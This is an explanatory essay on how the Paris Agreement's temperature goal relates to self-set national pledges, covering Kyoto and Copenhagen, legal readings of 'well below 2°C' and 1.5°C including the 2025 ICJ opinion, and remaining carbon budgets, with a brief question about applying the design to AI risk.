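# The Paris temperature goal and nationally determined contributions, and whether the design could work for AI risk

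## How the Paris Agreement joins a shared limit to self-set national pledges

The Paris Agreement is an international treaty on climate change. States adopted it on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Its members, or "parties", share the aim of limiting global warming to well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts toward 1.5°C. Each party also writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. Parties largely choose what their pledges contain. In late 2023, 195 parties had an NDC in place, according to *Interpreting the Paris Agreement in its Normative Environment* (Rajamani, 2024).

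The warming comes from greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide (CO2) from coal, oil and gas, along with methane, nitrous oxide and several industrial gases. They let sunlight in but slow the escape of heat to space. "Pre-industrial" refers to the climate before people burned fossil fuels on a large scale. The Agreement gives no dates for it, and climate scientists usually use the 1850–1900 average as an approximation because earlier thermometer records are sparse.

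A ton of CO2 warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted. A country that cuts its emissions therefore bears the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit, so each government has a reason to wait for others to cut first. States have been negotiating over this problem since the early 1990s.

### The 1992 convention and its yearly meeting

The Paris Agreement falls under an older treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* summarizes the Convention's aim as preventing "dangerous" human interference in the climate system. The Convention did not define "dangerous" numerically. It required states to draw up and publish programs for limiting their emissions. *Building Flexibility and Ambition into a 2015 Climate Agreement* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2014), written during the negotiations that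 led to Paris, notes that the Convention placed few constraints on the content of those programs.

The Convention also listed the industrialized countries in its Annex I and gave them heavier duties, including a yearly emissions inventory reviewed by outside experts. The list is based on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which means that all countries must act, but according to their past emissions, means and circumstances. For two decades developing countries interpreted this as a strict division between two fixed groups. The Paris Agreement repeats the principle and adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances". In *Three Models of Global Climate Governance*, Held and Roger interpret the added words as loosening the division, so that a country's duties can change as the country does.

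Parties to the Convention meet every year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. The same meeting governs the Paris Agreement, and in that role it is known as the CMA. Under Article 16 of the *Paris Agreement*, a state that belongs to the Convention but not to the Agreement can observe the CMA but cannot take part in its decisions. The United States is now in that position. Its withdrawal from the Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, while its exit from the Convention is not due until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

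Both bodies work by consensus, so a small number of objectors can stop a decision. COP31, which met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, closed without the overarching "pact" that its hosts had planned, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union, which had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They were writing for the Third World Network, which usually sides with developing countries, and European delegates would no doubt give a different account. More important here, though less noticed, parties again failed to agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, and the item moved to the next session's agenda.

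### Kyoto: negotiated targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first attempt at national limits. Its negotiators copied the method of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They set an overall cut, bargained over each country's share, and wrote the results into a legally binding annex. The Protocol bound 37 industrialized countries and the European Community to emissions cuts averaging 5% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. According to the UNFCCC's page *Kyoto Protocol*, it committed such countries to stabilize their emissions, which the Convention had only encouraged them to do.

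Article 3 of the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* limited each of these countries to an "assigned amount", the total it could emit over the period. Targets ranged from a cut of 8% to a permitted rise of 10%. A country that emitted 100 million tons in 1990, with a target of 8% below that level, could emit an average of 92 million tons a year, or 460 million over the five years. A country that exceeded its assigned amount could buy allowances from another country or credits from projects in the developing world. If it still fell short, it faced a stricter target in the next period.

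The Kyoto Protocol bound too few countries. Developing states had no targets and refused even voluntary ones, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem. The United States declined to ratify, in large part because China, India and other fast-growing economies were exempt. Critics also doubted the penalties, and Canada's case supported their doubts, since it used the Protocol's exit clause when it faced non-compliance. Held and Roger note that most countries with targets met them, though many observers credit circumstances outside the treaty. By the second round, the countries still willing to take a Kyoto target produced only about 14% of global emissions, according to Bodansky and Diringer.

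### Copenhagen: volunteered pledges

Governments had meant to settle what would follow the Kyoto Protocol at COP15 in Copenhagen in December 2009. The talks nearly collapsed, and in the last days heads of state drafted a short political statement, the Copenhagen Accord. Even that met opposition from Bolivia, Sudan and Tuvalu, among others, so the COP decided only to "take note" of the Accord rather than adopt it, according to IISD (2009), a research institute that follows the talks.

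The UNFCCC's draft of the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) named a temperature, 2°C, and ended with two blank tables for national effort. Annex I countries were to enter a percentage emissions cut for 2020 and a base year of their choice in the first table, and developing countries were to list "actions" in the second. The deadline was 31 January 2010, about six weeks after the draft.

Participation was far better than under Kyoto, and countries with more than 80% of global emissions made pledges. But the pledges were hard to compare because some states promised absolute cuts, while others promised a fall in emissions per unit of economic output, measures in a single sector, or targets that depended on foreign money. The Accord had no common accounting rules and did not require states to publish the forecasts against which they measured their own efforts. One commentator, whom Bodansky and Diringer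 quote, wrote of "breathtaking diversity" and "dubious rigor". Analysts soon calculated that even if every pledge were met, the world would be well off a path to 2°C.

### Why negotiators paired the two in 2015

Bodansky and Diringer set out the reasoning a year and a half before the Paris conference. How much a treaty achieves depends on how strict its commitments are, how many states take part and how many comply. Strict commitments tend to drive states away, as the Kyoto Protocol had shown. Letting states choose their commitments freely keeps them in, but they may then promise only what they already planned to do, which was the problem with the Copenhagen Accord.

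They saw several advantages in letting states write their own commitments. Domestic politics drives climate policy more than diplomacy does, so a government can more easily accept a commitment that builds on what it is already doing. It can also experiment, and if it knows it may revise its pledge should costs turn out higher than expected, it can start with a bolder one.

The main drawback of self-set pledges is the loss of reciprocity. A state's willingness to act depends largely on others acting too, but when each state decides alone, none can make a deeper cut conditional on another's. Pledges are also less credible because states can easily revise them. The proposed remedy was to add common rules on what information a pledge must contain, how states report on it and when they renew it, with a long-term goal as the benchmark for all the pledges. The case for this hybrid therefore rests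 on scrutiny achieving some of what bargaining did under Kyoto, and in 2014 there was little evidence that it would.

Governments were already moving toward self-set pledges before the Paris meeting. In Durban in 2011 they agreed that the next treaty would be "applicable to all", which ended the exemption for developing countries. In Warsaw in 2013 they invited every state to submit an "intended nationally determined contribution" well before Paris. China and the United States jointly announced their aims in November 2014. Many pledges were thus public before the final bargaining began, and the national numbers were never open to negotiation.

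The Paris Agreement has the same core features as the Copenhagen Accord. The article *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* examines why states rejected the accord in 2009 but celebrated the agreement in 2015. Held and Roger point to quiet diplomacy between the large emitters, the early pledges, public pressure and a French presidency that ran the conference better than the Danish one had. They think none of these was enough alone. If they are right, the design does not fully explain why states accepted the agreement, and a similar design could be rejected in another field, as it was in 2009.

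Bodansky (2016), in *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*, describes a "Goldilocks solution", neither so strong that key states refuse it nor so weak that it has no effect. He judged this modest approach a firmer foundation than Kyoto's, but said it was far too early to speak of success.

### The articles in working order

Five of the Agreement's 29 articles carry most of the mechanism.

- Article 2 contains the temperature goal, with its two figures of 2°C and 1.5°C; which of them is the real limit is a matter of dispute. It also ties the whole treaty to equity and to common but differentiated responsibilities.
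- Article 4 deals with the pledges. Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC, submit a new one every five years that goes further than the last, and pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it.
- Article 13 requires each party to report regularly on its emissions and on progress toward its NDC. Technical experts then review the reports.
- Article 14 provides for a global stocktake, a review of collective progress every five years. The first took place in 2023, and it does not grade single countries.
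- Article 15 sets up a committee of experts to help parties comply. The text requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it has nothing like Kyoto's stricter follow-up target.

Parties are supposed to take the stocktake's findings into account when they write their next NDCs. The 2023 stocktake came before a round of NDCs due in 2025 with targets for 2035. Lawyers call this process the "ambition cycle". Its premise, as Rajamani describes it, is that countries will find chances to do more as they carry out their pledges, and that this will encourage others to do more too.

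A party must submit an NDC but is not legally required to achieve the target in it. In its 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice interpreted the surrounding duties more strictly than many governments had, and held that a party's discretion over the content of its NDC is limited.

### The step that no article supplies

No article of the Paris Agreement converts the limit in Article 2 into amounts for the countries that pledge under Article 4. The treaty gives neither a total for the emissions that the limit still allows nor a formula for sharing that total. *The Paris Agreement: A New Beginning* (2016), a legal assessment, observed that the text contains no binding emission target. Held and Roger similarly note that the pledges were not designed to "add up" to the collective goal.

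The Agreement does mention emission levels for individual parties in one place. Article 4 allows a group of states, such as the European Union and its members, to act jointly, and the group must then notify the secretariat of the emission level it has allocated to each member. The group sets these levels by dividing its own pledge, so they don't determine how the worldwide limit is divided among all parties.

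Kyoto's national targets added up to a collective cut of 5%, and anyone could check the sum. But the 5% had no basis in science, according to Held and Roger, and would have done little for the climate even with full compliance. Paris sets a temperature as the collective goal, which is much closer to what people care about, but doesn't divide that goal into national amounts. Every party could submit its pledge on time, report honestly and hit its target, and warming could still pass 2°C.

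So governments, courts and researchers have to connect the limit to the pledges themselves, mostly outside the treaty text. They have to decide what the goal means and with what probability it must be met. They can then estimate how much CO2 the world may still emit, find a common unit for methane and the other gases, and argue over each country's share. Next, they have to work out what the law requires a pledge to contain, and how a promise of net-zero emissions by some later date links the pledge to the limit. Once countries have submitted their pledges for 2035, someone has to add them up and measure how far the total is from a safe emissions path. Independent groups judge whether individual countries are doing enough, since the stocktake doesn't cover this, and countries are supposed to close any remaining gap through the five-year cycle.

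Some people hope to use the arrangement well beyond climate. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international relations, wrote in 2015 that it might offer "a model for effective global governance in the twenty-first century". Held and Roger, who quote her, are less hopeful about it than she is, but more hopeful than its harshest critics. Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is one area where it might apply. A system that a company builds in one country could do harm in every country, and no world authority can set national limits. Could states agree on a single ceiling for that risk and stay under it through pledges that each state writes for itself?

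## What "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" toward 1.5°C require

Comparing national pledges with the Paris temperature goal first requires deciding what the goal means. Under Article 2.1(a), parties aim at "holding" warming to "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The article does not define "well below", set a date or state how certain success has to be. Lawyers and scientists have interpreted these points differently, so whether an emissions path meets the goal can depend on whose interpretation is used.

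### Where the two numbers came from

Schleussner, Rogelj and colleagues recount in *Science and policy characteristics of the Paris Agreement temperature goal* that European environment ministers adopted the 2°C limit in 1996 and the G8 group of large economies followed in 2009. At the Copenhagen conference later in 2009, about 100 countries asked for 1.5°C instead, but got only a promise to review the 2°C figure. The COP formally adopted "below 2°C" in Cancun in 2010, and the review ran from 2013 to 2015. It rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe and found several advantages in a 1.5°C limit, but noted large gaps in the research on 1.5°C.

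The Paris wording came out of that review. "Holding" warming below 2°C rules out a path that passes 2°C in 2060 and falls back below it by 2100. "Well below" strengthens the Cancun wording, and Schleussner and colleagues take it to increase both the margin under 2°C and the likelihood of staying there. "Pursuing efforts" describes conduct, so a government could meet that requirement even if warming passed 1.5°C.

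### Three readings of one sentence

On the most literal reading, 2°C (with a margin) is the limit and 1.5°C is an aspiration. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, accepts that the plain words suggest this and calls 1.5°C the "reach goal". National courts had trouble applying wording that names two temperatures. In the Dutch *Urgenda* case, judges ordered a 25% cut in emissions, which favored the 2°C threshold, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The German *Neubauer* decision described the aim as "well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C", which leaves unclear how much weight 1.5°C carries.

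Climate Analytics' *Understanding the Paris Agreement's Long Term Temperature Goal* (2022) reads the Agreement differently, as setting a single goal. The long-term limit is 1.5°C, and "well below 2°C" caps how far warming may temporarily exceed it. After any such excess, which climate scientists call overshoot, the parties would have to bring warming back below 1.5°C. Article 2 doesn't mention this return, and no other article states it as an aim. The institute derives it from the continuing nature of "pursuing efforts" and finds support in Article 4.1, under which parties aim to balance greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Temperatures would slowly fall if the world kept up that balance.

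Rajamani suggests a third possibility, that governments keep a range on purpose. References to 1.5°C in the main conference decisions grew from four in Glasgow in 2021 to 13 in Belém in 2025. But the decisions still reaffirm the whole range. Those from Baku in 2024 mention 1.5°C only as part of it, and the main Belém decision repeats Article 2.1(a) in full. Rajamani calls the range a "safety net" for states. Warming is about to cross 1.5°C, and governments that fear the political fallout of frustrating the treaty's purpose can still point to "well below 2°C".

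If warming peaks at 1.7°C and stays there for centuries, the parties will probably have succeeded on the literal reading, but they will have failed on the single-goal reading because they never brought the temperature down. If the goal is a range, each government can choose whichever conclusion suits it.

### The International Court of Justice chooses 1.5°C

In paragraph 224 of its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice acknowledges that the Paris Agreement presents "well below 2°C" as the goal and 1.5°C as an additional effort. It then cites two later decisions by the parties. In the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, they recognized that impacts would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C and resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. In Dubai in 2023, they encouraged all parties to submit emission targets "aligned with limiting global warming to 1.5°C".

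The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means. The Court held that the Glasgow and Dubai decisions were agreements of this kind, because they expressed "agreement in substance" on how to interpret Articles 2 and 4. It concluded that 1.5°C is the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal", and added that this fits the reference to the "best available science" in Article 4.1. The Court then used the temperature goal to interpret what a national pledge has to contain.

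Rajamani thinks this may be the opinion's most important contribution to climate law, and she sees good reasons to give 1.5°C more legal weight. But she objects that the Court did not examine exactly what the parties had agreed. They might have meant to discard the upper end of the range, or only to take the lower end more seriously, and the Glasgow and Dubai decisions both reaffirm the full range. The wording the Court quotes is also weak support. In Glasgow the parties resolved to "pursue efforts", a phrase already in Article 2. In Dubai they only "encouraged" targets aligned with 1.5°C, with the qualification "in the light of different national circumstances".

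The American Society of International Law's *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change* makes a similar point about the mild language, and adds that several states had argued for a looser view of the goal in their submissions to the Court. It is hard to find substantive agreement among states that were disputing the point there.

Rajamani also doubts that summit decisions can guide the interpretation of a treaty at all, because parties write them under pressure for attention-grabbing results. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland applied the Court's method to the Dubai phrase on "transitioning away from fossil fuels" and treated it as another agreed interpretation. But later conferences did not repeat the phrase, and by one account a dispute over it prevented the planned pact at Antalya in 2026.

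Rajamani lists other critics of the Court on this issue, including the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys and, writing together, Daniel Bodansky and the former US climate negotiator Susan Biniaz. Bodansky and Biniaz also worry about how the opinion as a whole will affect diplomacy. Lang and Koecke, in *Rising to the Occasion*, quote their concern about "unintended chilling effects". The 1.5°C finding could plausibly have such an effect. Negotiators often agree on encouraging language because it commits nobody, and they may be more reluctant to accept it if a court can later treat it as an authoritative interpretation. Lang and Koecke take the concern seriously but doubt that it justifies doing without courts on such an urgent problem.

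Judge Tladi reached the Court's result by a different argument, which, as Rajamani reports it, relies on the Agreement's science-based approach. Tladi argued in a separate declaration that, given what scientists now know, treating "well below 2°C" as the main target would "undermine the object and purpose of the Agreement". This argument does not depend on what diplomats wrote in Glasgow, and good evidence supports it. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, found discernible differences in impacts between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. Schleussner and colleagues had already reported that heat so extreme that it occurred on one day in 1,000 before industrialization would be about twice as common at 2°C as at 1.5°C, and that nearly all warm-water coral reefs would be at risk of long-term degradation at 2°C.

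Tladi shows that 2°C is a much worse limit than 1.5°C, but the same reasoning could support a limit below 1.5°C. An essay on Columbia Law School's climate law blog argues that 1.5°C is already inadequate for Africa, and faults the Court for elevating it without addressing regional differences in vulnerability and responsibility. Schleussner and colleagues say that turning "dangerous" climate change into a number requires political and legal value judgements, and that scientific assessments cannot recommend a level. To justify stopping at 1.5°C, Tladi has to rely on the treaty text, which includes both 1.5°C and 2°C.

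The opinion is not binding, but courts have begun to use it. In January 2026 the Hague District Court cited it in finding Dutch climate policy unlawful, because the policy did not make an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. A federal court in Brazil also cited it in a case on licensing coal plants, though that decision was overturned on appeal and a ruling on the merits is pending. The UN General Assembly has voted to endorse the opinion, according to Carbon Pulse's *UN adopting ICJ opinion boost for Paris Agreement, international climate treaties*. Climate negotiators have mostly ignored it. Rajamani found no reference to it in the Belém decisions, and among recent NDCs only those of small island states mention it.

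### From the words to a test

Even a firm choice between 1.5°C and 2°C is not enough to determine whether an emissions path meets the goal. Analysts must also decide what averaging period to use, what probability of meeting the limit to require, and how to treat overshoot, because paragraph 224 of the opinion does not mention any of these.

**Averaging period.** The average temperature for 2024 was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, but this did not breach the limit. The limit refers to long-term warming caused by humans, which scientists assess over 20 to 30 years, according to Climate Analytics' *Latest science on the 1.5°C limit of the Paris Agreement* (2025). Natural variability, including El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the Pacific Ocean, helped push up the 2024 figure. Climate Action Tracker, a project that assesses governments' climate policies, gives 1.3°C for the same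 year in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), evidently as a long-term figure. But the average of the past 20 years describes the climate of about ten years ago, so anyone who waited for it would learn of a breach a decade late. To avoid the delay, scientists have to estimate how much of the current warming humans have caused.

Warming is measured against a baseline temperature that is uncertain. When governments adopted the goal, the IPCC estimated that 1986–2005 had been 0.6°C warmer than 1850–1900. It has since raised its estimate of past warming by about 0.1°C because of better methods and wider coverage of places such as the Arctic, not because of further warming.

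Revisions to the temperature record make the 1.5°C limit ambiguous. Schleussner and colleagues assessed many of the impacts of 1.5°C as those of a world 0.9°C warmer than 1986–2005. On the revised record, that world is about 1.6°C above pre-industrial levels. Governments can keep the limit at 1.5°C, which makes it slightly stricter than the one they discussed in 2015, or raise it to match the physical climate they had in mind. Climate Analytics calls this choice a matter of value judgements and political guidance. If long-term warming is now about 1.3°C, the 0.1°C difference is half of the warming left before 1.5°C.

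Nobody knows exactly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, so modelers run each emissions path many times with different assumptions about how the climate responds. They then report the share of runs in which warming stays under the limit. They commonly use a 50% chance for 1.5°C and a 66% chance for 2°C. The 66% goes back to the Cancun goal of staying "below 2°C", which the scientific literature interpreted as a 66% chance of doing so. That probability, which the IPCC calls "likely", still leaves about one chance in three of passing 2°C.

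Climate Analytics argues that "well below" has to mean more than this, and proposes a 90% chance of staying under 2°C. The figure comes from the IPCC's strictest group of paths, which have a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. According to an IPCC footnote, these paths also have a "close to and more than 90%" chance of staying under 2°C. The proposal is reasonable but somewhat circular, because it assumes that the treaty requires paths compatible with 1.5°C and then uses those paths to define "well below 2°C". Someone who considers 2°C the real limit has no particular reason to prefer 90% to 80%.

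**Peak or end of century.** The word "holding" seems to require that warming stay under the 2°C limit even at its peak this century. The wording on 1.5°C is looser. Schleussner and colleagues found that most of the low-emission paths available in 2016 passed 1.5°C for a time before 2100. Governments in Paris seem to have had such paths in mind, because a decision they adopted alongside the Agreement asked scientists for scenarios that limit warming to below 1.5°C "by 2100". Even the IPCC's strictest group of 1.5°C paths includes some that are more likely than not to exceed 1.5°C at some point, with a chance of up to 67%.

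An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that on one path the best estimate of warming peaks at 1.7°C in the 2040s and falls to 1.4°C by 2100. Warming on this path has an 80% chance of staying below 2°C throughout, a 25% chance of never passing 1.5°C, and a 60% chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100.

| Test | Chance required | Chance on this path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
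| Below 2°C all century | 66% | 80% | Pass |
| Below 2°C all century | 90% | 80% | Fail |
| Below 1.5°C in 2100 | 50% | 60% | Pass |
| Below 1.5°C in 2100 | 66% | 60% | Fail |
| Below 1.5°C all century | 50% | 25% | Fail |

The baseline can also change the result. If the modelers used the old estimate of past warming, correcting it adds 0.1°C throughout. The best estimate for 2100 becomes 1.5°C, and the result of the 50% test for that year changes from a pass to borderline. Every path would fail a rule that no single year may exceed 1.5°C, because 2024 already exceeded it. Each of these tests also allows a different total of CO2 emissions.

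### After 1.5°C

Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to cross 1.5°C around 2030. In November 2026, it replaced its "Paris-compatible" pathways with "Paris-aligned" ones. In these, warming peaks at around 1.7°C in the 2040s, returns below 1.5°C by 2100, ideally to 1.2–1.3°C, and keeps falling after that.

Whether such a path satisfies Article 2 depends on the reading. The single-goal reading permits it, as long as 1.7°C counts as "well below 2°C" and the temperature comes back down. The tracker unsurprisingly agrees, since Climate Analytics helps run it, and Schleussner and several of his co-authors on the 2016 article worked there too. This fairly small group contributed a good deal to the overshoot reading. Neither of the passages the Court quoted from Glasgow and Dubai mentions overshoot.

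For those who take 2°C as the limit, returning to 1.5°C is optional and only the margin below 2°C matters. A peak of 1.7°C leaves 0.3°C, and a peak of 1.8°C leaves 0.2°C. Both peaks are best estimates, so if the uncertainty around them is wide, either path could fail to give a 90% chance of staying below 2°C. Climate Analytics also lists, as a possible interpretation, a stricter version of the single goal in which warming must never exceed 1.5°C. The tracker's new pathways fail that version, and soon every other path will too.

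Once warming passes 1.5°C, the Court's finding could support two opposite conclusions. One is that the parties have missed their primary goal and only "well below 2°C" remains. The other is that they must bring warming back under 1.5°C. Rajamani and the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj defend the second in the journal *Science*. According to Oxford Law Faculty's *Lavanya Rajamani co-authors article in 'Science' journal*, they argue that crossing 1.5°C intensifies states' responsibilities to cut emissions and makes adaptation and compensation for climate damage more urgent. Governments may still find the first conclusion more convenient because it lets them fall back on "well below 2°C."

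Returning to 1.5°C after an overshoot would not undo all the damage. Climate Analytics warns that exceeding 1.5°C makes the world more likely to cross tipping points, with irreversible ice losses. Interpreting the goal to allow overshoot also makes it hard to show that a pathway fails to meet it, because an analyst can reconcile almost any peak well below 2°C with the goal by assuming that people will remove enough CO2 from the air later in the century. Climate Action Tracker insists that removal must add to emissions cuts, not replace them. It projects warming of 1.9°C in 2100, with no return below 1.5°C, even if governments keep every promise they have made, including their net-zero targets.

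## Turning a temperature limit into a carbon budget

Governments can control emissions but not temperature, so someone has to convert a warming limit into a quantity of CO2 before comparing it with national pledges. That quantity is the remaining carbon budget, the total CO2 the world can still emit while keeping warming under a stated level with a stated probability. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 130 billion tons from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At the current rate of about 42 billion tons a year, that would last a little over three years.

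### Why the total matters and the timing hardly does

The warming CO2 causes is nearly proportional to the total CO2 people have ever emitted. If the total doubles, the warming roughly doubles, whether the emissions took 50 years or 150.

Two opposing effects produce this straight line. Each extra ton of CO2 in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already blocks most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. This alone would slow warming as emissions add up. But as the total grows, the oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of each new ton, so more of it stays in the air. Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the yearly Global Carbon Budget, reports that the ocean took up 27% of CO2 emissions in 2016–2025 and the land 22%. In the models, the land took up 19% less and the ocean 8% less than they would have without climate change and natural variability.

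A ton of CO2 from a Victorian steam engine contributes about as much to today's warming as a ton from a car in 2010, because two effects of the ocean roughly cancel. If CO2 emissions stopped, the ocean would keep absorbing the gas, which would cool the planet. But as the ocean warmed, it would also absorb less and less heat from the air, which would offset the cooling. In most climate models, the temperature then stays about level for decades.

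Unlike CO2, methane breaks down within a decade or two, so the warming it causes depends mainly on how much people are emitting at the time. The carbon budget covers only CO2 and allows for other gases separately.

Climate scientists call the slope of the line the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tons of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. The upper end is more than twice the lower end, which is the main reason a budget has to be stated with a probability.

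### The calculation for 1.5°C

The IPCC's method works out how much more warming CO2 can cause within the limit, then divides that by the slope:

remaining budget = (warming limit − warming to date − future warming from other gases − warming after CO2 emissions stop) ÷ slope − correction for feedbacks

For a limit of 1.5°C, Forster and colleagues use these inputs:

- Warming to date is 1.24°C. This is the human-caused part, averaged over 2016–2025.
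- Future warming from other gases is 0.10°C. The figure also includes the effect of sulfur pollution from coal and oil, which forms particles that reflect sunlight. As countries burn less of these fuels, the planet loses that cooling.
- Warming after CO2 emissions stop is zero as a central estimate.
- The correction for feedbacks is 7 billion tons, for effects such as thawing permafrost that the other terms miss.

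Subtracting 1.24 and 0.10 from 1.5 leaves 0.16°C for CO2. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tons, that allows about 356 billion tons. But the 1.24°C of warming to date is a ten-year average, so this amount applies from the middle of the decade, around the end of 2020. The world emitted 213 billion tons between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting those emissions and the 7 billion tons for feedbacks leaves 136 billion. The published figure is 130 billion, and the small difference probably comes from rounding in the printed inputs.

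Asking for a higher probability of staying below 1.5°C amounts to assuming a steeper slope. With a slope of 0.63, the top of the IPCC's likely range, 0.16°C of warming allows only 254 billion tons from the middle of the decade, or 34 billion from 2026. That is close to the 30 billion tons that Forster and colleagues publish as the budget for an 83% chance.

The budget will run out slightly before warming reaches 1.5°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates that the 130 billion tons will last until 2029. Human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade, which would bring it to 1.5°C around 2030. The budget runs out first because the calculation reserves 0.10°C for future warming from other gases.

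### The latest budgets

Forster and colleagues repeat the calculation for higher limits. The table gives their budgets in billion tons of CO2 from the start of 2026, and how many years each would last if emissions were 42 billion tons a year.

| Limit | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 130 (3 years) | 80 (2 years) | 10 (3 months) |
| 1.7°C | 500 (12 years) | 390 (9 years) | 250 (6 years) |
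| 2°C | 1,050 (25 years) | 860 (20 years) | 600 (14 years) |

If emissions fell in a straight line to zero instead of staying level, each budget would last about twice as long.

The competing interpretations of the Paris goal therefore allow very different amounts of CO2. A two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 2°C leaves 860 billion tons. Climate Analytics' stricter proposal of a 90% chance lowers this to 600 billion. An even chance of never passing 1.5°C leaves 130 billion, less than a sixth of the first figure.

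The Global Carbon Project, an international research network that tallies emissions every year, publishes its own budgets. For a 50% chance of meeting each limit, its January 2026 budgets were 170 billion tons for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The two groups almost agree on 2°C. Their 1.5°C budgets differ by 40 billion tons, which is only about a year of emissions but nearly a third of the smaller estimate.

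The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, from November 2026, puts the network's latest carbon budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tons, or less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Total CO2 emissions will probably still reach a record 43.3 billion tons in 2026, because emissions from peat fires and forest loss in Southeast Asia outweigh the small fall in emissions from fossil fuels.

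Neither estimate has fallen by as much as the world emitted. The Global Carbon Project's fell by 20 billion tons in a year, and Forster and colleagues' 1.5°C estimate stayed at 130 billion. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-caused warming turned out in the latest reassessment to have risen less than expected, which largely offset another year of emissions. A difference of 0.02°C is enough to do that. An estimate can therefore stay the same while the world keeps using up the budget.

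### Why the IPCC's 500 became 130

In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 500 billion tons of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The remaining budget is now 370 billion tons lower. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 billion tons of the drop to emissions from 2020 to 2025.

Most of the rest comes from better models of pollutants other than CO2. These give more weight to the cooling that the world will lose as sulfur pollution declines, and they lower the budget by around 100 billion tons. A newer set of emissions scenarios takes off another 10 billion, and the unexpectedly high warming of recent years a few tens of billions. (The rounded items add up to slightly more than 370.)

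About a third of the drop is therefore a correction to the original estimate. A country that adopted a share of the 500 billion tons in 2021 and kept to it would now be over its share of the corrected budget. The next correction could raise or lower the budget.

### How each choice changes the result

Small changes to the inputs have large effects on the budget when the allowed warming is only 0.16°C. The table starts from the standard estimate for 1.5°C and changes one choice at a time. The figures for other gases use Forster and colleagues' margin of about 200 billion tons either way. The last two rows repeat the worked calculation with a different value for warming to date.

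| Choice | Budget for 1.5°C (billion tons) |
|---|---|
| Standard estimate, 50% chance | 130 |
| 67% chance | 80 |
| 83% chance | 30 |
| Deeper cuts in other gases | About 330 |
| Shallower cuts in other gases | About −70 |
| All observed warming, not only the human-caused part | 100 |
| Human-caused warming of 1.21°C to date | About 200 |
| Human-caused warming of 1.29°C to date | About 25 |

**Methane and other gases.** The standard carbon budget estimate assumes that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulfur dioxide by about 80%. The sulfur cuts are fairly safe to assume, because they follow from burning less fossil fuel. The methane cut is less certain. Much methane comes from cattle, rice fields and landfills, and emissions held steady in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If they don't start falling soon, the published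 budgets are too large. The climate scientists Konstantin Weber, Reto Knutti and Cyril Brunner argue in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) that reaching net-zero CO2 will not keep peak warming well below 2°C without stringent methane cuts.

**Temperature record.** Scientists use three statistical methods to separate human-caused warming from natural variation. For 2016–2025 the methods give 1.21°C, 1.22°C and 1.29°C, and the standard estimate is their average. Each hundredth of a degree corresponds to about 22 billion tons of CO2, or six months of global emissions, so the 0.08°C gap between the lowest and highest results corresponds to about 180 billion tons, more than the whole remaining 1.5°C budget.

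Revisions to the emissions record matter much less. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Project recently raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tons a year, largely because cement reabsorbs less CO2 than it had assumed. Over the five years that the worked example subtracts, the revision adds about 1.5 billion tons.

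The percentages in these budgets cover only uncertainty about the slope. Forster and colleagues also ran a version that allows for possible warming or cooling of about 0.19°C after emissions stop, and that averages two climate models for the effect of other gases. In that version, the 1.5°C budget is 190 billion tons at 50%, zero at 67% and minus 220 billion at 83%. The 2°C budget at 67% hardly changes, at 830 billion tons. The 1.5°C budget is probably close to zero and could already be below it, while the 2°C budget is much firmer.

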